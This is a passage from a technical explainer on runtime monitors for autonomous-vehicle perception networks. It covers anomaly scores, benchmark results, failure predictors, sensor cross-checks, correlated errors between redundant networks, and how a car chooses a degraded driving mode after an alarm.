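An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately on the same data. Monte Carlo dropout imitates one with a single network, running it several times on the same image and switching off a different random set of units each time. The score uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero for a certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. With p̄ as the average prediction, the disagreement is

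s = H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the individual predictions

A monitor that used H(p̄) alone could not distinguish an ambiguous image from disagreement among the networks. Suppose four networks classify a distant figure, and each assigns 50% probability to "pedestrian" and 50% to "cyclist". H(p̄) and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.69, so the disagreement is zero, and all four predictions indicate an ambiguous image. If two networks instead assign 100% to "pedestrian" and the other two assign 100% to "cyclist", H(p̄) is still 0.69, but the average entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. This suggests that the training data was not sufficient to determine how to classify the figure.

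Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If all four label the armchair as "road", the disagreement score is zero. An ensemble of four needs about four times the computing power of one network.

### Comparing images with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned images to give similar vectors to an image and a text that describes it. A monitor can compare the vector v of an image region with the vectors tₖ of phrases for the known classes, such as "a road" or "a car":

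s = 1 − max over k of (v · tₖ) / (‖v‖ ‖tₖ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. One such method, VL4AD, also uses phrases for unfamiliar objects. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) points out that VL4AD depends on a hand-written list of concepts. The list can include only objects that someone has foreseen, such as mattresses, so it does little for unknown-unsafe situations.

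According to *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), vision-language models also lack an explicit representation of where objects belong. A traffic cone in the lane is a hazard, but it matches the phrase "traffic cone" just as well as a harmless one at the roadside does.

### Boxes and pixels

A classification network gives one answer per image, so its monitor needs only one score. An object detector gives a box and a class for each object it finds, and a monitor can score each box. These scores can reveal that something labelled "car" doesn't look like a car. If the detector misses an object, as it missed the lorry in the fog, the monitor has no box to score. Few methods are designed for this task, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) names only three.

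Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, so a monitor can apply the same formulas to each pixel and produce a map of scores. Every object then gets a score, but there are many more chances for a false alarm. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, scored pixels by how little they resembled road and got false alarms from manhole covers, lane markings, kerbs and the car's own bonnet. They removed many of these by estimating depth and discarding regions level with the surrounding road. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) found that the scores that worked best for whole images did not necessarily work best for pixels.

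Newer segmentation networks first propose masks, which are soft outlines of regions, and then classify each mask. The method in *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", exploits this. If mask i covers a pixel with strength mᵢ and belongs to class k with probability pᵢ(k), the evidence for class k at that pixel is

qₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) · mᵢ

and the score is s = −Σₖ tanh(qₖ). It is highest when no known class claims the pixel.

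### How good the scores are now

Road-anomaly benchmarks mostly use two measures, average precision (AP) and FPR95. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the monitor flags. FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

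A detector can have a low FPR95 but poor precision because anomalies usually cover a small share of the image. If a mattress covers 2,000 pixels of a 2-million-pixel image, an FPR95 of 1% means about 20,000 pixels are falsely flagged and 1,900 are correctly flagged, a precision of 9%.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track, with 100 images of unusual objects anywhere in the scene, and an obstacle track, with 412 images of mostly small objects on the road. The older scores do badly on both:

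| Method | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 28.0% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.9% | 13.1% | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.9% | 50.3% | 28.9% | 69.5% |
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 77.2% | 17.7% | 91.1% |
| VL4AD (2024) | 78.7% | 0.6% | 92.9% | 3.3% |
| LARAD (2026) | 90.6% | 0.07% | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| SAFe (2026) | 95.5% | 0.04% | 95.9% | 4.1% |

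Much of the improvement comes from better features. SAFe estimates how probable each patch's features are under the known classes, then averages the scores over segments outlined by another model. An early method that also estimated feature densities reached only 0.8% AP on the obstacle track. When Delić and colleagues replaced features learned from labelled photographs with features learned from unlabelled ones, without changing the network architecture, average AP on their validation images rose from 51.9% to 68.7%.

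Another part comes from outlier exposure, which means training the network on images that contain stand-ins for unknown objects, usually cut out of other photo collections. In an experiment by Shoeb and colleagues, this raised the obstacle-track AP of an entropy score from 42.7% to 81.5%, but lowered the network's accuracy on familiar classes by about two percentage points. They ask whether objects still count as unknown once a network has trained on something similar. The benchmarks contain too few kinds of object to test this fully, with 31 distinct obstacles in the obstacle track.

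Fishyscapes, another long-standing benchmark, has two parts. Static consists of ordinary street scenes with objects pasted in, and the other part uses real photographs of small obstacles from the Lost and Found dataset. SAFe reaches an AP of 99.6% and an FPR95 of 0.004% on the validation images of Static, but does worse on the real photographs, at 81.3% and 11.0%. Mu and colleagues list 93.6% and 0.54% for PixOOD on the real photographs, while Delić and colleagues report 40.6% and 8.9%. The two groups may have used different versions of PixOOD or counted different parts of the image, but a gap that large makes small differences in the rankings hard to trust.

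A monitor's scores can depend heavily on which pixels are counted. Many benchmarks count only the road area and ignore buildings, trees and sky. When de Martino and colleagues tested one PixOOD monitor on the road area of Lost and Found images, it had an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%. On the full images, AP fell to 0.2% and FPR95 rose to 70.5%, because the monitor flagged so much beside the road. A car that uses this monitor also needs a reliable way to find the road in every frame.

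Scores can also get much worse when the scenery changes. ISSU, a newer benchmark, tests methods both after training on its own images and after training on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes. UNO, a 2024 method with an FPR95 of 0.2% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track, had an FPR95 of 1.2% on one set of ISSU obstacle images after training on ISSU, but 90.8% on the same images after training on Cityscapes. SAFe did much better, at 1.7%, although its FPR95 for anomalies anywhere in the scene was 17% to 20%. A monitor like UNO would be least reliable on roads unlike its training data, where it is most needed.

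Lidar results are further behind. On STU, a dataset of real road hazards, Li and colleagues reached an AP of 61.3% and an FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 5.2% and 58.1% for an ensemble. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) limits this evaluation to objects within 50 metres, the distance the taxi needs to stop from 72 km/h. On *DriveOSS*, a harder dataset that includes night, rain and snow, the best FPR95 that Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) measured was 32.7%.

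Most of these methods look for unfamiliar textures, so they can miss a familiar object in the wrong place. Mu and colleagues addressed this by cutting objects out of street scenes, pasting them onto the road and training their LARAD network to flag them. Adding 6,000 such images to the training data raised average precision on a third benchmark, RoadAnomaly, from 92.1% to 94.1%. LARAD still raised false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains.

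Pixel scores also overstate how well a monitor finds whole objects. *OoDIS* (2024) introduced a benchmark that requires a separate outline for each anomalous object. SAFe's AP is 95.5% for pixels, but on the OoDIS version of the obstacle track it is 66.7% when an outline must overlap the true one by at least half, and 41.7% under a stricter measure.

SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, and in that time the fog taxi would travel 154 metres, past the lorry it needed to detect. LARAD processes about 14 frames a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. de Martino and colleagues ran a small version of PixOOD, at reduced resolution, at 75 frames a second on an embedded computer. Scores computed from logits are the fastest, adding at most 0.25 milliseconds per frame in the DriveOSS tests.

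### Setting the threshold

AP and FPR95 don't require a threshold chosen in advance, but a car needs one before it drives. Developers can set it using only familiar data. They run the monitor on recorded drives not used for training and set the threshold so that, say, 5% of frames score above it. This sets the false-alarm rate on similar roads, but the detection rate remains unknown.

Verifying a strict limit on false alarms takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor running at 10 frames a second averages at most one false alarm per 10 hours, developers need about 30 hours of driving without any false alarm. This figure assumes that frames are independent, which they aren't in practice, so developers need more.

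The other approach is to collect examples of anomalies and lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of them. The result depends on how well the examples represent what the car will encounter. To test this, Yan and colleagues chose thresholds on 17 recorded sequences and applied them unchanged to 16 others. With the best method, the monitor wrongly marked or missed about 92 laser points for every one it correctly marked as anomalous. The monitor marked so many familiar points as unknown that the network's accuracy on known classes fell from 41% to 23%.

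FPR95 has two opposite definitions. Road benchmarks set the threshold to detect 95% of anomalies. Work on image classification often sets it to accept 95% of familiar images, as in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), and FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. Under this second definition, a monitor with an FPR95 of 0% still raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar images.

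### What a 5% false-alarm rate means on the road

At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that flags 5% of ordinary frames raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the alarms would come in bursts. If each burst lasted three seconds, there would still be an average of one burst a minute.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on how rare danger is. If u is the share of frames that are unsafe, d the share of those that the monitor flags and a the share of safe frames that it flags, then

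share of true alarms = d·u / (d·u + a·(1 − u))

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is unsafe and the monitor catches 95% of unsafe frames. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about one alarm in 5,300 is true. Lower rates help in proportion:

| Safe frames flagged | False alarms per hour | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 1 in 2 |

This calculation is generous to the monitor, because it assumes that unsafe frames look unfamiliar, and some don't.

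SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% can't go directly into this table, because it is calculated over pixels rather than frames. If the road fills 500,000 pixels of each image, 0.04% is an average of 200 falsely flagged pixels per frame. If those pixels formed one small patch in every frame, a monitor that reacts to any patch of that size would raise 36,000 alarms an hour. If they were all concentrated in one frame in a thousand, the monitor would raise 36. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so developers have to count false alarms per hour on ordinary drives.

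Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more anomalies through. In the earlier example, fog shifts a normally distributed score by two standard deviations. A threshold that flags 5% of clear frames catches 64% of foggy ones, while one that flags only 0.001% of clear frames catches about 1% of foggy ones. Catching 95% of foggy frames at that lower false-alarm rate, judging each frame alone, would require a shift of almost six standard deviations. If the shift is smaller, the monitor has to combine several frames before the car changes its driving mode.

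## Checking perception outputs for errors

An unfamiliarity score is only indirect evidence of an error. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether three standard unfamiliarity scores could pick out everyday photographs in which YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed a person. The scores had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

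Other monitors check for the errors themselves. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that these monitors have no correct answers to compare with while the car drives, so they need a substitute, such as a second network trained to recognise the first one's failures, another sensor, or the previous few frames.

### Predicting errors from the network's activity

Labelled recordings show which frames a network gets wrong, and a second network can learn what those frames have in common. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, built such a predictor in four steps:

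1. They trained an object detector to find people and cars, using 60% of a collection of driving images.
2. They ran it on another 20% and calculated its mean average precision (mAP) for each frame. This score falls when the detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or places its boxes badly.
3. They marked every frame below a chosen mAP as a failure.
4. They trained a small classifier to recognise failures from the detector's last convolutional layer, using the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel.

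On the road, the classifier needs only the detector's internal activity. AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 when both networks were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.59 to 0.86 when the test images came from a different dataset, which is closer to what happens under drift.

The predictor flagged 52% to 66% of failed frames on the familiar collection and 79% to 82% on the unfamiliar one. It therefore seems to work best where a car needs it most, but Rahman and colleagues don't report how many good frames it flagged. In the case with an AUROC of 0.59, it flagged 81% of failures. If the curve of caught failures against false alarms has its usual concave shape, the predictor must also have flagged at least 64% of good frames in that case.

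A frame with many correct detections can have a high mAP even if the detector missed a pedestrian, so newer predictors learn from frames labelled by whether the detector missed anything. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) also combines features from four layers, using a small attention network to learn how much weight to give each. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across two detectors and two datasets. At 0.72, the predictor overlooked only 3% of failed frames, but an AUROC that low suggests it also flagged more than half of the good ones.

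Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, applied the idea to lidar and to short sequences of frames. In 15% of their test frames, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing at identifying these frames, probably because they contain more objects and so more chances for one confident detection. Using four frames instead of one raised the predictor's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. To catch 95% of the failed frames, the predictor had to flag 76% of the good ones, so an alarm raised the probability of a missed road user from 15% to only 18%. With a stricter threshold, it caught half of the failed frames and flagged 24% of the good ones, and an alarm raised the probability to 27%. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the predictor alongside other evidence rather than as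 an alarm by itself.

Zimmermann and colleagues' own method uses DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, to compute a description of each photograph separate from the detector's features. Two small networks convert this description and the detector's features into vectors of 64 numbers. Training makes the vectors point in the same direction if the detector found everybody and in different directions if it missed somebody, so the angle between them serves as the score. AUROC on everyday photographs was 0.93. With a threshold that rejected 5% of the good images, the detector had found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images.

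In rain, snow and fog, the same threshold raised the figure only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The average across six unfamiliar kinds of image, which also included sketches and tattoos, was 34.2%, although the paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The improvement also comes entirely from rejecting difficult images, and a car that rejects an image still has to drive through the scene.

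### Estimating accuracy at night, in rain and in snow

Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, estimate a segmentation network's accuracy without training a monitor on its failures. They use Monte Carlo dropout, with five runs per image and 20% of the units off in each. Each run votes for a class at every pixel. If class i receives a share vᵢ of the votes and the winning class receives v_max, the uncertainty at that pixel is

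u = 1 − exp(v_max) / Σ exp(vᵢ), summed over the classes with at least one vote

For each pixel, a unanimous vote scores 0, a four-to-one vote 0.35 and a three-to-two vote 0.45. The image's score is the average over all pixels. A developer can set several thresholds for this score, for instance one for notifying the system, a higher one for slowing down and a third for entering a safe state.

When the network was trained only on daytime images, the rank correlation between the score and the network's true error was 0.68 on new daytime images, 0.77 at night and 0.68 at dawn. When it was trained only on clear-weather images, the correlation was 0.74 on new clear-weather images, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. The score therefore ranks images about as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones, which most of the predictors above cannot do.

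Ranking images is easier than deciding when to brake, though. Vogt and colleagues didn't test any threshold, so they report neither a false-alarm rate nor the share of dangerous frames caught. Their correlations also don't support their inference that the score tends to underestimate the error, because a correlation below 1 shows only that the ranking is imperfect.

Averaging over the image also hides disagreement about small objects, so the monitor could detect nightfall but would hardly react to one missed lorry. If the taxi's lorry covers 2,000 pixels of a million-pixel image, complete disagreement about those pixels adds only 0.0016 to the score, while ordinary video scored about 0.03.

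Five runs per frame take a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried a single run on each of several successive frames. This reduces the work for three frames from nine runs to three. But the scene moves between frames, and that movement looks like disagreement between runs. The score for three frames rose from 0.022 to 0.033 at 30 frames a second, and it reached 0.118 with nine frames at a lower frame rate. A fixed threshold could therefore raise an alarm just because the car was driving fast.

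### Comparing camera, lidar and radar

Different sensors have different weaknesses. Fog hides a lorry from a camera far more than from a radar, and darkness hardly affects lidar. If a taxi's radar reports a stationary object 140 metres ahead and its camera network reports an empty road, one of them is wrong, even if the camera image looks normal.

In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built a "function monitor" that compares a list of objects from a camera network with one from a lidar network. It calculates a safety zone from the car's speed and steering angle and ignores everything outside it. It then tries to pair the objects in the two lists by class, distance, width and height. If an object is still unpaired when a time limit expires, the monitor reports an inconsistency, which is meant to trigger a degraded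 mode.

They tested it on a stationary model car, an eighth of full size, in three scenes:

| Scene | Seen by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden dummy outside the safety zone | Lidar only | Consistent |
| Wooden dummy inside the zone | Lidar only | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the zone | Both | Consistent |

All three results were correct, but they show only that the program follows its rules. Nothing in the tests moved, the researchers had arranged for one sensor to miss the dummy, and they left the degraded mode for later work. The two lists weren't fully independent, because both took their distances from the lidar. And because the rules treat two empty lists as consistent, the monitor would have reported no problem if both networks had missed the dummy.

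A disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. An object that only the lidar detects could be a pedestrian in the dark or a cloud of exhaust. With three sensors, a developer could take a majority vote, but in fog the camera and the lidar might both miss a lorry and outvote the radar that correctly detected it. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman note in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that such comparisons depend on having enough correct outputs to expose the incorrect ones.

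### Following objects from frame to frame

A monitor with only one sensor can compare the perception network's outputs over time. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes a rule that no object may appear or disappear for less than T seconds. If T is half a second and the camera delivers 10 frames a second, the output breaks the rule when a pedestrian vanishes from it for two frames and then returns.

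A rule that raises an alarm when a pedestrian disappears from the network's detections and then reappears does so only after the network has recovered. If the network never detects the pedestrian again, the rule raises no alarm. It also raises false alarms when someone passes behind a lamp post.

An object's class should also stay the same from frame to frame. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) describes a monitor that tracks each object into the next frame and raises an alarm if its class has changed, such as from "pedestrian" to "car". The monitor is guaranteed to catch every such change as long as the tracking error stays below a known limit. Other monitors learn their rules from data. One in the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) learns the usual size of a bounding box at each position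 in the image, so it would raise an alarm if the box around a distant pedestrian were far too large.

These checks need little computing power and no ground-truth labels, but they catch only errors that come and go or look implausible. If the network misses a lorry in every frame, the checks won't detect the error because the outputs are consistent.

### Testing the sensor itself

Some errors start before the sensor data reaches a neural network, and a monitor can check for their causes directly. If part of the camera image never changes while the car is moving, the lens is probably dirty. A large area at maximum brightness suggests that the sun or another car's headlights are dazzling the camera. For lidar, the monitor can count the pulses that never return and those that bounce back from within a few centimetres of the housing. Tesla's monitor for poor camera visibility is one such monitor.

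Such an alarm indicates its cause, so the car can respond to that cause by washing the lens or no longer relying on that sensor. The tests can also raise false alarms, because a patch of night sky changes little and an open field returns few lidar pulses.

Sharp, complete data can still be wrong. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues camera, lidar and radar faults, including vibration that shifts the sensors relative to each other, heat that changes their calibration, and processing delays that leave a radar's list of objects out of date. A test for dirt or glare would miss all of these. Comparing the sensors' outputs might catch them, since the same car would appear at two different distances.

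### A second classifier under simulated drift

Two studies from the University of Siegen measured how much drift harms a network and then added a check on its output. In the first, *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv8 to recognise speed-limit and stop signs in the CARLA driving simulator. When they tilted the signs and changed the light and weather, precision fell from 99% to 58% and recall from 99% to 56%. After training on altered images as well, the network reached about 97% on both measures.

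The test set contained only four samples of each of eight signs, so a single missed sign changed recall by about three percentage points. The follow-up study, *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, 2025), describes this result as an accuracy loss of almost 40%. In its own test on 600 altered images, accuracy fell from 99% to 81%. The size of the loss evidently depends on which changes a team simulates.

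The follow-up added a second classifier that receives only the part of the image inside YOLOv8's box. If the two networks classify the sign differently, the car enters a safe state until it receives a reset signal. On the 600 altered images, YOLOv8 made 112 errors and the second classifier made 29. Their disagreements triggered 120 alarms, of which 105 were for YOLOv8's errors and 15 were false. The whole check took about 31 milliseconds per image.

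Hossain and colleagues report only two errors shared by both networks, but their other figures imply more. If the second classifier corrected 105 of YOLOv8's 112 errors, the networks shared seven. If YOLOv8 was right on 15 of the images behind the second classifier's 29 errors, they shared 14. Independent errors would have overlapped on about five images, which is more than two but fewer than seven or 14, so the published counts don't show whether the networks tend to fail together.

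The pair wasn't tested on ordinary images. Based on the two networks' separate error rates on such images, between 0.4% and 1.6% of ordinary sign images would put the car into the safe state. If YOLOv8 doesn't find a sign, the second classifier has nothing to check and the system moves on to the next image.

All the images came from the same simulator, which draws each type of sign from the same digital models in training and testing. Real signs fade, collect stickers and get hidden by branches, and real cameras add flaws to the image. The studies are good evidence that changes in tilt and lighting can cause errors in a network trained without them, but not of how much accuracy a car on the road would lose. Rahman and colleagues' results on real images suggest that the loss can be just as serious. The mAP of one of their detectors fell from 0.377 to 0.182 when they ran it on another collection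 of images. The Siegen researchers present the second classifier as a defence against drift that nobody trained for, but they chose every change in the test themselves.

### When the check fails together with the network

A second check helps most if it fails on different objects. Suppose a perception network misses one object in 1,000, and a second network used as a check also misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximation for misses that aren't independent:

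P(both miss) ≈ ρ·p + p²

Here p is the miss rate of each network and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the networks always miss the same objects. Because p is so much larger than p², even a small correlation dominates the result:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss the object | First network's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
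| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 89.9% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,670 | 40.0% |

With a correlation of 0.6 between the two networks' errors, adding the second network makes the system only 1.7 times as safe as the first alone, compared with 1,000 times if the errors were independent.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for similar networks. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and small photographs and measured correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using different architectures barely changed it. The Siegen design uses a different architecture but the same training images. On the eighth of the images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was at least 0.99, so a monitor triggered by low confidence or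 disagreement would miss nearly all errors on those images.

Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to stand in for different sensors, reduced the correlation further, but it was still too high to deliver the promised benefit. Cameras, lidar and radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so a real car may do better, though weather can still affect several sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports tests on Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, which combines camera and lidar. Simulated rain on both sensors led to an average of about 39 safety violations, compared with 0.2 for mist.

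A developer can't assume that the correlation is low. Showing that it is no higher than 0.001 takes nearly four million independent labelled examples by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the combined system directly takes about as many.

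## Choosing a driving mode after an alarm

The mode rule assigns a degraded mode to each alarm. Any of these monitors can raise a false alarm, so developers have to weigh the drawbacks of slowing down unnecessarily against the risk of driving on when an alarm is real. The rule is ordinary software that developers can read line by line, unlike a perception network.

### The ladder of modes

The usual modes form a ladder, from slightly more careful driving to a full stop:

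| Mode | What the car does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious driving | Lowers its speed and leaves larger gaps | Perception that still works at short range |
| Reduced sensing | Ignores a suspect sensor and relies on the others | Another sensor that covers the same area |
| Restricted driving | Avoids some manoeuvres or roads, such as overtaking or motorways | A route that allows this |
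| Human help | Asks a remote assistant or, at Level 3, hands over to the driver | An available person and enough time |
| Stop | Performs a minimal risk manoeuvre | A reasonably safe place to stop |

The car doesn't have to go through the fallback modes in order. If the outline of a lorry appears 60 metres ahead, it has to brake at once. Some modes may also be unavailable when the car needs them. Fog that obscures the camera's view may also weaken the lidar that should replace it, and a car that needs to leave the motorway may be ten kilometres from the next exit.

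### Entry, exit and hysteresis

Developers can write the mode rule as a state machine, which is a set of modes with conditions for moving between them. If the fog taxi entered cautious driving when its monitor's score rose above 3 and left when the score fell below 3, a score varying between 2.9 and 3.1 in patchy fog would switch the mode several times a second. Hysteresis prevents this by making the exit condition stricter than the entry condition. The taxi might enter cautious driving after three successive frames above 3, and leave only once the score has stayed below 2 for 30 seconds. Driving at 49 km/h instead of 72 during that wait adds about ten seconds to the trip.

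Perception confidence can rise above a threshold and then fall back. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign and averaged the confidence of five object detectors. In one run, with heavy rain, fog, a low sun and a tree partly covering the sign, the average rose above 0.75 when the car was about 20 metres away, then dropped below it and stayed high only from about 8 metres. A rule that restored normal driving as soon as confidence passed 0.75 would have done so while the networks were still unreliable.

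A wrong exit condition can be dangerous even if the car entered the right mode. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars because some had stopped for school buses and then driven on too early. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the cars could set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

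A state machine also needs rules for less tidy cases:

- If two alarms call for different modes, the car takes the more restrictive one.
- A severe alarm takes effect at once, while recovery goes one step at a time.
- A request for help has a time limit. If nobody answers within, say, ten seconds, the car stops.
- After a stop with no known cause, only a person can restart the trip.

An invented mode rule for a driverless taxi could look like this:

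| Alarm | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | Cautious driving at a speed that suits the visible range | Leave the main road, then stop on the shoulder |
| Dirty or dazzled camera | Wash the lens and rely on lidar and radar | Stop if no other sensor covers that direction |
| Sensors disagree about free space | Treat the space as occupied and slow down | Stop and ask a remote assistant |
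| Unfamiliar object in the lane | Slow down and prepare to stop | Stop before the object and ask a remote assistant |
| Unfamiliar scene, no known cause | Cautious driving, no overtaking | Ask a remote assistant, and stop if there is no answer |

An unknown-unsafe situation would most likely trigger the last alarm, if any, and the rule can prescribe only general caution for that alarm. Driving slower helps against many hazards because it leaves more time to react and shortens the braking distance, although slow or stopped cars can endanger others.

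### Waiting for more than one frame

The taxi's entry condition requires three successive flagged frames. If frames were independent, the monitor that flags 5% of ordinary frames would flag three in a row with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, which would reduce false alarms from 1,800 an hour to about 4.5. The taxi travels 4 metres in the 0.2 seconds between the first frame and the third.

The added delay is 0.2 seconds only if the monitor flags every frame once the fog begins. In the earlier example, a threshold that flagged 5% of clear frames caught 64% of foggy ones. At that rate, the monitor needs an average of 7.8 frames to produce three alarms in a row. Requiring three alarms among the last five frames is a compromise, because one missed frame doesn't restart the count:

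| Entry condition | False alarms per hour | Average wait in fog |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1,800 | 0.16 s |
| Three of the last five | 42 | 0.50 s |
| Three in a row | 4.5 | 0.78 s |

These figures assume that frames are independent. Suppose that a false alarm in one frame is followed by another in the next frame 80% of the time. The same 1,800 flagged frames then form 360 bursts with an average length of five frames, and 230 of those bursts last at least three frames. Requiring a run of 21 flagged frames would reduce false alarms to about four an hour, but it would delay the alarm by at least two seconds, or 40 metres at the taxi's speed.

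Hysteresis makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one keeps the taxi in cautious driving for at least 30 seconds. At 4.5 false alarms an hour, this adds up to about two minutes an hour. At 230 an hour, occurring at random times, the taxi would spend about 85% of the trip driving slowly for no reason. Developers therefore have to choose the persistence rule and the exit condition together.

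### How slow is slow enough

"Slow down" needs a number. If R is the distance at which the perception network reliably detects an obstacle, the car has to react and brake within R:

R = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. Solving for the speed gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aR)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a range of 60 metres allows a speed of 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A range of 30 metres allows about 13.6 m/s, or 49 km/h. Halving the range lowers the allowed speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

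Rain can reduce both the range and the grip of the tyres. Vassilev and colleagues use a version of this formula with the friction between tyre and road. For a driver who reacts in one second at 30 mph, it gives a stopping distance of 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Friction that low limits braking to about 2.4 m/s², which lowers the permitted speeds:

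| Perception range | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 2.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 72 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 30 m | 49 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 15 m | 33 km/h | 27 km/h |

Reaction time runs until the brakes engage, so it includes any frames the car waits for to confirm an obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California. With a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, a car that detects obstacles 30 metres ahead and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in time from 44 km/h, compared with 49 km/h at 0.5 seconds.

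The speed rule covers stationary obstacles. On a narrow road, an oncoming car also uses up part of the visible distance, so each car must be able to stop within about half of it.

### Which weather shortens the range most

The rule works only if R is right for the current conditions. The car can't measure this range directly, so it has to infer it from things it can measure, such as fog density or the height of the sun. Vassilev and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST, measured how such conditions affect five widely used object detectors in the CARLA simulator.

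The first set of tests covered 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction in front of a stop sign. The car approached at 30 mph. Perception passed if the average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance used for a dry road, and then stayed above 0.75.

Fog and a low sun did the most harm, especially together. The sun's lowest position was ten degrees below the horizon, so the low-sun result concerns darkness more than glare. Rain also contributed to failures. On one rainy night, with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance. It rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55, and passed 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres.

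The rainy runs were more dangerous than the results show, because the researchers used the dry-road stopping distance for all of them. A car that needs 51 metres to stop on a wet road would have had to recognise the sign from twice as far away.

Weather alone doesn't determine the range, though. In clear daylight with the same ambulance in the way, the networks reached the required confidence only within 13.55 metres. The speed rule allows 31 km/h at that range, but a monitor that checked only the weather would have permitted full speed.

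These tests used only one type of object and only camera networks trained on everyday photographs rather than driving data. A few drives with a real car confirmed that perception degrades in the expected direction. The tests indicate which conditions should lower the speed limit, but a developer would have to measure the actual ranges with the car's own sensors and networks.

### Modes that the hardware can support

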